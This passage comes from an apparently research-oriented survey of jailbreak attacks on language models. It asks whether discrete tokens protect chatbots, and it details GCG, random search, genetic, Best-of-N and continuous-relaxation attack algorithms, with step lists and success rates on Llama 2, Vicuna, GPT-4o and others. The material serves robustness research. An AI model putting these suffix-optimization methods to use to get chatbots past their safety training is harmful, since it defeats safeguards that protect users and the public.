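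The attack works for any pattern of mistakes. The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and uses random completions of the input to estimate how likely a mistake is. If some value for the current coordinate would raise that chance by about 1/√*n* or more, the attacker uses it. If no value does and the existing one lowers the chance, the attacker swaps it for one that doesn't. Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate alone. To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the average number of changes is at most:

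$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

With a million coordinates, an initial error rate of 10% and a target of 99%, the formula allows about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the input. With 1,000 coordinates, it allows more than 1,000 changes, so it guarantees nothing.

The independence assumption doesn't hold for language, since "Barack" makes "Obama" far more likely to follow. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody remark that their proof extends to dependent coordinates if each new coordinate is drawn to fit the changes already made. For text, this would be like having a language model continue from the changed text after each change. Someone attacking a chatbot could do this because they don't have to stay close to an original text.

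The initial error rate is a bigger obstacle. If ordinary prompts produced a harmful reply one time in a million, a text would have to be longer than 20 trillion tokens for the bound to be smaller than its length. The theorem therefore neither provides nor rules out a practical attack on a well-trained chatbot.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which computational hardness protects a classifier. The construction starts with any classifier that an attacker can fool by making small changes to the input. It adds a digital signature to each legitimate input, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with the matching public key. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if it doesn't match. To fool it, an attacker must change the input and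 forge a signature for the new version. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature, but one with realistic computing power would have to break the signature scheme.

In the full construction, each input carries its own public key. Garg and colleagues encode the key so that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. The protection therefore depends on limiting how much the attacker can change. An attacker who could replace the whole input could create a new pair of keys and sign anything, and in a jailbreak the attacker writes the whole message.

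The signature check also gives the search no guidance, because an almost correct signature fails just as a random one does. Token-forcing loss does guide the search, because it falls whenever a swap makes the target text slightly more likely. This guidance is the most important difference between finding a suffix and finding a key.

Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness could protect practical tasks such as image classification. They also proved a converse. If a classifier resists attackers with realistic computing power but not those with unlimited computing power, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. P ≠ NP is not known to imply this average-case hardness, so proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish this kind of protection.

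### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even well-studied beliefs about hardness can turn out to be false. The standard NP-complete problem (both NP-hard and in NP) is 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, each offering three alternatives. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

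AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power of roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than the hypothesis allowed. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that is faster than the hypothesis allowed. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

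Researchers had used ETH and a stronger version of it to derive lower bounds on the time needed to solve many other problems. Those bounds have lost their support, although Fortnow notes that they may still be true. P versus NP was still open in December 2026.

Refuting ETH doesn't make token search fast. Lei and colleagues' NP-hardness result doesn't rely on ETH. They prove it by a reduction from Subset Sum, which the new algorithm doesn't speed up because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best methods for Subset Sum still take about 2^(*n*/2) steps.

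Translating a suffix attack into 3-SAT would be far worse than trying every suffix. A 20-token suffix contains 312 bits, so brute force takes 2^312 tests. A 3-SAT version would have to describe the model's whole calculation, and a model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token. Even with one variable per multiplication, the 3-SAT algorithm's exponent would have to be more than 20 million times smaller than the number of variables to match brute force.

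The algorithm is also impractical for 3-SAT itself. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat CDCL, a method that practical solvers already use.

The refutation gives attackers no new tool, but it is a reason to be careful about relying on unproved hardness. ETH survived 27 years of study by specialists, whereas the belief that suffix search is hard rests on a few years of attempts with methods that researchers keep improving.

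### Images made discrete on purpose

Developers can also make images discrete to see whether that protects a classifier. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) converts each pixel into a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. In an example from *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), which uses ten levels, a pixel value of 0.33 becomes 1110000000. Raising the pixel to 0.337 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel.

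Buckman and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it rose from 93.20% to 94.30%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated the defense the same year. They noticed that in its original evaluation, images crafted against a different model, one without thermometer encoding, had cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had cut it only to about 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without that access, so the white-box attack must have been missing many adversarial examples.

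Their method runs the real encoding to calculate the classifier's output but substitutes a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. The approximation can be as simple as a ramp in place of each sudden jump. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the general technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation. Against this attack, thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images, achieved 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself and less when combined with thermometer encoding.

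Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. The defense makes gradients useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. *Stochastic Substitute Training* avoids the useless gradients in another way, by training substitute models and crafting adversarial images on them.

Tokens are partly a case of obfuscated gradients. Turning text into embeddings involves a jump, much as thermometer encoding does, and the weak text attacks of early 2023 made chatbots look safer than they were. The comparison is only partial because thermometer encoding happens inside the classifier, so the attacker can still submit any pixel value and can brighten a pixel slightly if the approximate gradient points that way. With ten levels and a limit of 0.031 per pixel, about 60% of evenly spread pixel values are close enough to a threshold to cross it.

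The defeat of thermometer encoding is good evidence that a discrete step can hide weaknesses without removing them, but weaker evidence that approximate gradients would find those weaknesses in text. An attacker on text can submit only tokens, so the approximation has to remain accurate over the whole distance from one token to its replacement.

### Cryptographic hardness and a few days of GPU time

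In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept that a defense can legitimately rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as many real security systems do. But they distinguish hardness on a cryptographic scale from a defense that takes an attacker only "a few days of GPU time" to break. They argue that nobody should call a defense secure in the complexity-theoretic sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

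The search used by the 2023 version of GCG is far from intractable. It uses 513,000 model evaluations per suffix, slightly less than 2^19, whereas trying every key of a standard 128-bit cipher takes 2^128 tests. Even if one model evaluation takes a billion times as much computation as testing a key, trying every key would still take about 2^79 times as much computation as the GCG search.

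## Searching over tokens directly: guided swaps, evolution and random search

The argument that discreteness protects models depends on attackers having no effective way to search when they can submit only whole tokens. This was largely true in early 2023, when ARCA succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time. More effective methods have appeared since, and they differ mainly in what the attacker learns from each attempt: a gradient, a probability, the text of a reply, or only whether the attempt worked.

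### Guessing what a swap will do

An attacker with the weights can't follow the gradient in small steps, but they can use it to guess the effect of replacing one token with another. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a candidate, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. The estimated change in the loss is:

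$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}$$

For example, suppose the old embedding is (1, 0), the new one is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.5). The new embedding minus the old one is (−1, 1), so the estimate is −1 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.7. If the estimate is right, the swap roughly doubles the probability of the target text, because e^0.7 is about 2.

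HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, used this estimate to choose which characters to change in the input of a text classifier. One gradient calculation is enough to score every possible swap at every position. With 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, that makes about a million estimates for roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model.

The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate all the way from the old embedding to the new one. Suppose that after moving a fraction *s* of the way, the true change in loss is −0.7*s* + *s*². At *s* = 0.01 the change is −0.0069, close to the gradient estimate of −0.007. The loss reaches its minimum at *s* = 0.35, where it has fallen by about 0.12, but at *s* = 1, where the new token is, it is 0.3 higher than at the start. Someone attacking an image could stop about a third of the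 way along, but someone attacking text has to go all the way to the new token, so a swap that is predicted to lower the loss a lot can raise it instead.

### GCG: a shortlist from the gradient, a decision from the loss

GCG gets around this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, the attack works like this:

1. Compute the gradient and estimate the effect of every single-token swap in a 20-token suffix.
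2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. That leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of them at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes to get its true loss.
5. Move to the suffix with the lowest loss and start again. Stop after 500 steps.

The attacker tests 512 of about a million possible swaps per step. Over 500 steps, that makes 256,000 tests, whereas trying every swap would take 500 million. (The 513,000 evaluations that Jain and colleagues gave for GCG would fit 1,000 steps, each with 512 tests and one gradient.) A misleading gradient wastes some of the tests but does no other harm, because the attacker chooses among the tested swaps by their true loss. The algorithm moves to the best of the 512 even if it is slightly worse than the current suffix, which may help it escape dead ends.

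AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues, works nearly the same way as GCG, but it picks one position before each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step. The table shows both methods' success rates on two open chatbots from 2023.

| Model | Method | Exact harmful text | One suffix per request | One suffix for many requests |
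|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

For the first column of results, the model had to produce a specific harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. For the other two, it only had to make a reasonable attempt to fulfill a harmful request. The last column shows how a single suffix optimized on 25 requests performed on 100 new ones.

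Letting the search choose among positions raised the success rate on exact strings from 3% to 57% on Llama 2, with no change to the model and no extra tests. One likely reason is that AutoPrompt uses a whole step on a position even if no swap there would help. So anyone who had used the 2020 method to measure these models' robustness would have greatly overestimated it.

At Fort's rate of 8.3 attack tokens per output token, forcing a 16-token output would take about 130 attack tokens. GCG used 20 in the exact-string experiments. The two tasks are far from identical, because Fort used random tokens as targets and attacked a tiny model, but a better search and more predictable targets evidently reduce the number of attack tokens needed by a lot.

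GCG was still missing suffixes that existed. On Llama 2, a single suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while separate searches, each for one request, succeeded only 56% of the time. The two figures come from different requests in the same benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if one fixed suffix works on most requests, then most requests have a working suffix, and many of the separate searches failed to find one. (The shared search also used more computation, because it had to test each candidate on up to 25 requests.)

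### Ten short searches instead of one long one

A greedy search can commit early to a change that looks good and then be unable to reach a better result, like the attacker in the restaurant review example who starts with "lovely". In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by splitting GCG's 500 steps across several runs. Their method, BOSS, makes ten separate runs of 30 steps, picks four of the ten resulting suffixes, continues each for 50 more steps and chooses the best of all 14 suffixes.

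They optimized one suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200 others from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% for ordinary GCG to 78.7%, and the search time fell from 471 minutes to 195 on a consumer graphics card. Both versions use 500 updates, so the time saving presumably comes from how the runs were organized on the card.

The paper's comparisons suggest that the way BOSS chooses between suffixes matters at least as much as the breadth emphasized in the title. Ordinary GCG uses the average loss over all the requests, which can mislead because a suffix can keep lowering the loss on requests it has already broken while making no progress on the hard ones. BOSS also considers how many requests have a loss below a threshold and the average loss on the hardest half. Success was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used this rule only to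 pick the four suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. Breadth and selection do depend on each other, since a single run leaves only one suffix to choose from.

The smaller differences in this paper may be unreliable, because the standard deviations in one appendix table are placeholders, according to its caption. The input also included an instruction on how to begin the reply, so the results were not due to the suffix alone.

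### How much the gradient contributes

Computing a gradient takes extra time and memory. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced this step in GCG with a prediction. They ran the model forward only to an intermediate layer and used a linear formula to predict the gradient from the activations there. Fitting the formula requires real gradients, so the attacker still needs the weights. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the tests of the true loss.

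The table gives their success rates on HarmBench. The last column is for a different attack on the same models. That attack adjusted the request's embeddings directly in ten gradient steps.

| Model | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% |

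The predicted gradients worked as well as the real ones, within the margin of error, and where the attacks worked at all, the predicted gradients produced successful suffixes 2 to 2.4 times as fast. The success rates on Llama 2 are well below those of Zou and colleagues, probably because these searches were much shorter. GCG with real gradients took only about five to ten seconds per suffix.

The embedding attack did better on all three models and took only a second or two per request. This is evidence that discreteness makes attacks harder, although the two columns differ in other ways. The embedding attack could alter the whole request slightly, while GCG could only add a suffix, and the embedding figures cover only requests that the model refused at first. Results also varied widely between models, even though all three read tokens. GCG succeeded ten times as often on Qwen2.5-3B as on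 Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was also the hardest to attack through its embeddings, so something other than discrete tokens must account for part of its resistance.

A predicted gradient may be good enough because the prediction is accurate, or because testing candidates on the true loss finds good swaps almost regardless of which ones are shortlisted. As a control, Ciosek and colleagues tried completely random suffixes, which did much worse than GCG on both Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. But that control left out the loss tests as well as the gradient, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

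*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compares RAILS, a random search method, with GCG, which uses gradients. RAILS makes random single-token swaps, computes the loss for each and moves to the best one, without a handwritten prompt. The attacker needs only the model's next-token probabilities. With a budget of 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix, the basic version of RAILS succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 2 (plus or minus 4 points), and GCG succeeded 45% of the time (plus or minus 5).

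On this model, then, the gradient contributed little or nothing. Rando and colleagues were right that token search is "close to random search", but random search turns out to work quite well. This counts against premise 3, which was that losing the gradient would leave attackers with search too weak to matter.

Nurlanov and colleagues then nearly doubled the success rate without improving the search. They selected 100 of the suffixes it had already tried, half for their low loss and half from random points in the search. They generated the model's full reply to each and used a classifier to check which replies were harmful. Submitting just one suffix chosen this way succeeded 78% of the time. Checking full replies helped because a model can begin with the target words and still refuse. A stricter loss, which penalizes the attack as soon as the reply departs from the target, mattered much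 less, since removing it only lowered success from 80% to 77%.

The paper's main result for Llama 2 is a 90.2% success rate, compared with 43.9% for GCG. That version of RAILS tested up to 614,000 candidates and could submit 20 final prompts per request, so most of the gap does not come from a better way of choosing swaps. On average, RAILS first succeeded after 12 steps on Vicuna, 61 on Llama 3 and 173 on Llama 2, or about 12,000, 62,000 and 177,000 evaluations at 1,024 per step.

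### When small random changes make progress

A lock with 20 dials, each with 50,000 settings, can take up to 10⁹⁴ tries to open if it gives no feedback until every dial is right. If each dial clicks at its right setting, opening the lock takes at most a million tries.

Random search works if the loss reflects partial progress toward a successful attack. Changing one token should usually change the loss only moderately, so that most suffixes one token away from a promising suffix are also promising. A reasonable share of the changes must lower the loss, and those improvements must lead toward a suffix that works instead of ending at one that no single swap can improve. The loss must also be a decent measure of what the attacker wants.

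The share of helpful swaps also determines how much gradients help. If 1% of all swaps lower the loss, 512 random ones will include about five improvements, and the attacker has little need for a gradient shortlist. If only 100 of the million possible swaps help, a random batch of 512 has only a 5% chance of including one. But if a gradient shortlist of 5,120 swaps included half of those 100, a batch of 512 drawn from it would contain about five. Gradients should therefore matter most on models where improvements are rare, and the result on Llama 2 may not carry over to models that are harder to attack.

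Random changes had already done surprisingly well on older systems. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers built on BERT, an earlier language model, by replacing words with others of similar meaning or use. On movie reviews, with no limit on how much the text could change, repeated random swaps fooled the classifier 98.7% of the time and took 16 queries on average. A genetic algorithm succeeded 99.6% of the time but needed about 2,600 queries. The random method changed 38% of the words, compared with 10% for the genetic algorithm. The paper concluded that the benchmark was so easy that it couldn't distinguish good search methods from bad ones.

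Chatbots with safety training are harder targets, and the best-known random search attack on them starts with a handwritten prompt template. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adapted the template to some of the models and added a 25-token suffix. At each step, the attack changes a few neighboring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if it raises the probability that the reply starts with a particular agreeable word. The attacker needs access to that probability but not to the weights. The search takes at most 10,000 steps and can restart up to ten times, for a maximum of about 100,000 queries, though one run was usually enough.

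The attack succeeded on all 50 test requests for every model in the Llama 2 chat family, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. It also broke R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, once Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to a template containing an example of the unwanted behavior. It is unclear how much of this success came from the search, since the template alone reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A good template probably gives the agreeable word a noticeable probability from the start, which small changes can then raise.

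For the harder requests, they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, which made the search much faster and more successful on many models. This fits the picture of the loss above. Suffixes that work on one request tend to be close to suffixes that work on another, so the search has less far to go. They also won a 2024 competition to find hidden trigger strings in sabotaged models, using random search over a restricted set of tokens.

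Longer suffixes give a random search a much larger space to cover, but up to a few dozen tokens, at least, the extra solutions seem to make up for this. In Nurlanov and colleagues' tests, success on Llama 2 was highest with 40 to 60 tokens, although shorter suffixes transferred better to closed models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 25 tokens was nearly optimal on Gemma.

### Evolution with nothing but the replies

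Many chatbots don't reveal probabilities. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, attacked models using only the text of their replies. They used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search that keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best:

1. **Population.** Start with 10 to 30 random suffixes of 20 to 60 tokens.
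2. **Scoring.** Add each suffix to 50 harmful requests and measure how close the replies are in meaning to the desired ones. A separate model converts both texts to embeddings for the comparison.
3. **Selection.** Keep the best fifth unchanged. To choose each parent for the rest, draw two suffixes at random and take the better one.
4. **Crossover.** Cut two parents at the same random point and exchange the ends. Parents A B C D E and V W X Y Z, cut after the third token, produce A B C Y Z and V W X D E.
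5. **Mutation.** Replace some tokens at random, then return to scoring.

After 100 generations, a population of 10 has used 50,000 queries and a population of 30 has used 150,000. Crossover is useful if part of a suffix has some effect by itself, because it can combine good parts from two parents. If the tokens work only as a whole, cutting the suffix destroys its effect.

The reported success rates were 90.7% to 98.4% on Vicuna and 95.5% to 99.7% on Llama 2. The Llama 2 rates are higher than GCG's, even though this attacker had far less information. But Lapid and colleagues had prompted the models to begin with one fixed phrase if they knew the answer and another if they didn't, and they counted a reply as a success if it contained the first phrase and none of five listed refusals. A model could meet that standard without giving any useful help, and Llama 2 met it 16.3% of the time with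 no attack.

A similar algorithm did much worse in another test. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 generations with a population of 10 and scored each suffix on 20 requests, for a total of about 20,000 queries. On Llama 3.2 3B, success rose from 6% without a suffix to at most 19.6% with suffixes built from meaningful English sentences, and to 12% with suffixes of random tokens. Qwen2.5-3B already complied with 93% of the requests without a suffix, which left little room for improvement.

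The budget was smaller and the model newer, but the scoring may also have held the search back. A suffix scored −1 whenever the reply contained a refusal phrase, however close the model had come to complying. A suffix that raised the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand would still almost always score −1. An attacker who could see the model's probabilities would notice that improvement, but it would be very hard to detect from refusals alone.

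One remedy is to start from a prompt that already works. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) began with a handwritten jailbreak prompt and had a language model reword it to create the first population. The attack swaps whole sentences between prompts and mutates some prompts by having a language model rephrase them. It also scores each word by the average success of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with the best-scoring words. A simpler version without the word scores got stuck, while the full version kept improving. The resulting prompts read like ordinary text. The attack needs the target model's probabilities because it scores prompts by token-forcing loss.

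AutoDAN's success depends heavily on the model. In figures that Nurlanov and colleagues collected, it succeeded 90.2% of the time on Vicuna, the same as GCG, but only 2.4% of the time on Llama 2, where GCG reached 43.9%. Staying close to a known jailbreak makes the search much smaller, which helps if a similar prompt works on the model, but not if developers have trained the model to refuse that kind of prompt.

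### Sampling without any search

The simplest attack makes each attempt independently of the ones before. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random superficial changes to a request, such as scrambling letters and changing capitalization, and submitted one version after another until the model gave a harmful reply. The attacker needs only the model's replies and a way to recognize success. With up to 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

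This method doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, because it doesn't follow a path. It only requires that successful inputs are common enough to hit by chance. Ciosek and colleagues' control gives some idea of how common they can be. A single random suffix succeeded on 8.1% of HarmBench requests to Llama 2, though the model may have answered some of those requests without it.

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of attempts *N* roughly according to a power law:

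$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model. If *b* were 0.3 and half of all requests succeeded within 100 attempts, for example, the formula predicts that 84% would succeed within 10,000.

For a single request, success would grow faster than this. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, the probability that all *N* fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. But *p* differs between requests. Suppose half are easy, with a *p* of 1 in 10, and half are hard, with a *p* of 1 in 10,000. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the easy requests and about 1% of the hard ones have succeeded, roughly 50% in total. After 10,000 attempts, the total is 82%. With a wide enough range of difficulty, the average can follow a power law, because at every stage the remaining requests are the harder ones.

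With a power law, defenders and attackers can extrapolate from small tests and estimate when blind sampling will need a very large number of attempts. In the example with *b* = 0.3, raising success from 84% to 99% would take about 130 million attempts per request.

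## Turning tokens into continuous mixtures, and how the methods compare at equal compute

GCG and random search swap one token for another. A continuous relaxation instead replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, which the attacker can adjust in small steps by gradient descent, much as with an image. The attacker must then turn the mixtures back into tokens, which often ruins the attack.

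### What rounding does to a good mixture

In a relaxed suffix, each position holds a probability vector, a list of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, with one weight for each token in the vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. If "cat" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2) and "dog" has (0.7, 0.6), an even mixture of the two gives (0.8, 0.4). A one-hot vector is the special case where a single token has all the weight.

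The loss changes smoothly with the mixture weights, so the attacker can adjust all of them (about a million for a 20-token suffix) in one step, whereas GCG replaces only one token per step.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a suffix has two positions, each of which can hold token A or token B. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the weights on B, and let the loss be:

$$(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2$$

The even mixture (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0, so gradient descent stops there. But rounding both positions up gives (1, 1), and rounding both down gives (0, 0), each with a loss of 1. Rounding therefore removes all of the attack's strength, a drop called the discretization gap, even though the real text (1, 0) has a loss of 0.

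A luckier starting point avoids the problem in this example. From (0.6, 0.2), gradient descent raises both weights equally until it reaches (0.7, 0.3), which rounds to (1, 0). Rounding is riskier when there are thousands of tokens to choose from at each position. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the loss rose sharply when an optimized mixture was rounded directly. The optimized vectors usually spread their weight over many tokens, so the nearest real token was far away.

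Another remedy is to penalize mixtures. If the attacker adds $x_1(1-x_1) + x_2(1-x_2)$ to the loss, the loss is 0.5 at the even mixture and still 0 at (1, 0). Any slight imbalance, such as (0.51, 0.49), now lowers the loss, and gradient descent continues from there to a pair of real tokens. If the penalty is large from the start, each position converges to whichever token happens to be ahead, and the attacker loses the benefit of exploring mixtures. If the penalty is added too late, the positions are still mixtures when the attacker rounds them to real tokens, and the rounding makes the attack worse.

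### Sampling tokens and projecting onto them

GBDA, the method that almost never worked on Vicuna in 2023, originally targeted text classifiers. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, had it search for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Each position has an adjustable number θ for every token, from which the attacker draws random samples using a formula known as the Gumbel-softmax:

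$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

Here $g_j$ is random noise, drawn separately for each token, and *T* is a temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, θ contains their logarithms, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. At *T* = 1, the sample is the mixture (0.51, 0.44, 0.05). At *T* = 0.1, it is (0.82, 0.18, 0.00), which is much closer to a single token. The formula is smooth, so the attacker can compute how changing θ would affect the loss.

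Sampling can reduce the discretization gap. In the two-position example, the average loss over randomly drawn pairs of whole tokens is the original loss plus a penalty for splitting probability between tokens. At higher temperatures the samples are themselves mixtures, so this penalty is weaker. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that the Gumbel-softmax does not by itself make the underlying probabilities settle on one token.

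If the probabilities don't settle, the attacker can draw many texts and hope one works. At (0.5, 0.5), half of all draws are perfect pairs. But if a suffix contained ten such pairs and all had to be right, only one draw in 1,024 would succeed.

GBDA was strong against classifiers. It cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%, while penalizing unnatural wording and changes of meaning. Its later failure on Vicuna therefore does not show that relaxation fails on text in general. An attack on a classifier only has to make any wrong label score highest, which is probably easier than making a chatbot produce a specific phrase.

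*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, which rounds to real tokens during the search instead of at the end. PEZ keeps an adjustable embedding for each position. At every step, it finds the real token nearest to each embedding, computes the gradient at those tokens and uses it to update the adjustable embeddings, so the model only processes real tokens.

In the two-position example, suppose the copy is at (0.2, 0.4). It rounds to (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2 for each position. With a step size of 0.1, the copy moves to (0.4, 0.6), which rounds to (0, 1), where the loss is 0. The attacker must keep the copy between steps, because replacing it with the rounded version would move each position from 0 to 0.2 and then back to 0 every time. Wen and colleagues took the idea from researchers who train neural networks with weights limited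 to two values, where the same problem arises.

PEZ was designed mainly to find text prompts for image generators, and it did that well. On one collection of images, an eight-token PEZ prompt reproduced the target images almost as closely (a similarity score of 0.697) as a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of phrases (0.707). PEZ has been much weaker as an attack on chatbots. One likely reason is that it uses the gradient at one token to choose another some distance away and, unlike GCG, doesn't test several candidates and discard the bad ones.

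### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, to mixtures of tokens. "Projected" means that after each step the algorithm moves the result back into the permitted range. The attack works like this:

1. Start with a random mixture at each position.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and change all the weights accordingly. Some may become negative, and they may no longer add up to 1.
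3. Move each position to the nearest valid probability vector (the simplex projection). This subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative ones to zero, with the amount chosen so that the rest add up to 1. For example, (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0).
4. If a vector is still too spread out, push it away from the even mixture of its remaining tokens (the entropy projection). The measure of spread is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, which is 0 for a single token. The vector (0.65, 0.35, 0) has a spread of 0.455. With a limit of 0.32, it becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0).
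5. Take the token with the most weight at each position, measure the loss of that real text and save it if it is the best so far.
6. Return to step 2 with the mixtures, not the rounded text.

Because of step 5, the attack doesn't depend on where the search ends. Many of the mixtures it tries can round badly, as long as one rounds well. The full method can also add and remove tokens gradually, and it restarts from the best suffix if it has made no progress for a while.

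Geisler and colleagues compared three attacks on Vicuna, using 100 prompts and a time limit of 60 seconds per prompt.

| Method | Success rate | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

Projected gradient descent took about 1,700 steps in that time and GCG about 18. Geisler and colleagues report that, across their experiments, projected gradient descent matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the compute. The times favor their method somewhat, because they attacked 25 prompts at once and divided the total time by 25. An attacker with only one prompt wouldn't get the full speedup. They had also tuned the method on Vicuna, and GCG's 83% after only about 18 steps suggests Vicuna was an easy target.

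Even so, the gap between 87% and 40% shows how much the design of a relaxation matters, since both methods follow gradients through mixtures at nearly the same speed. Most of the improvement came from working directly with the weights instead of sampling them. The entropy projection only lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin of error.

The search also narrowed the options. On one example prompt for another model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, the average number of tokens with any weight at a position fell from about 65,000 to 10. For 20 positions, that reduces the number of possible suffixes from about 10⁹⁶ to 10²⁰, which is still far too many to test. Geisler and colleagues note that the attack sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better real suffix, and that effective real suffixes seem much harder to find than effective mixtures. Discreteness still made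 the attack harder here, though not enough to stop it on Vicuna.

### Narrowing the mixture as the attack improves

ADC, the method of Hu and colleagues, ties the number of tokens in each mixture to how well the attack is going. After every step, each position keeps only its *S* largest weights, where:

$$S = e^{\,\text{number of target tokens the model still gets wrong}}$$

The rule narrows each position toward a single token only when few target tokens are still wrong. If ten are wrong, each position may mix about 22,000 tokens, which is hardly a restriction. With three wrong, the limit *S* is 20, and with none wrong it is 1, so each position holds one token and the mixture is real text. When *S* isn't a whole number, some positions keep one more token than others. With one target token wrong, for example, *S* is 2.7, so 14 of 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two.

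The search must also be able to bring back tokens it has dropped. Many relaxations, including GBDA, compute the token weights by applying the softmax function to other numbers. Hu and colleagues point out that this makes a token's gradient proportional to its weight, so a weight near zero hardly changes. ADC avoids this by adjusting the weights directly. It also uses very large steps and several random starting points to keep the search from getting stuck.

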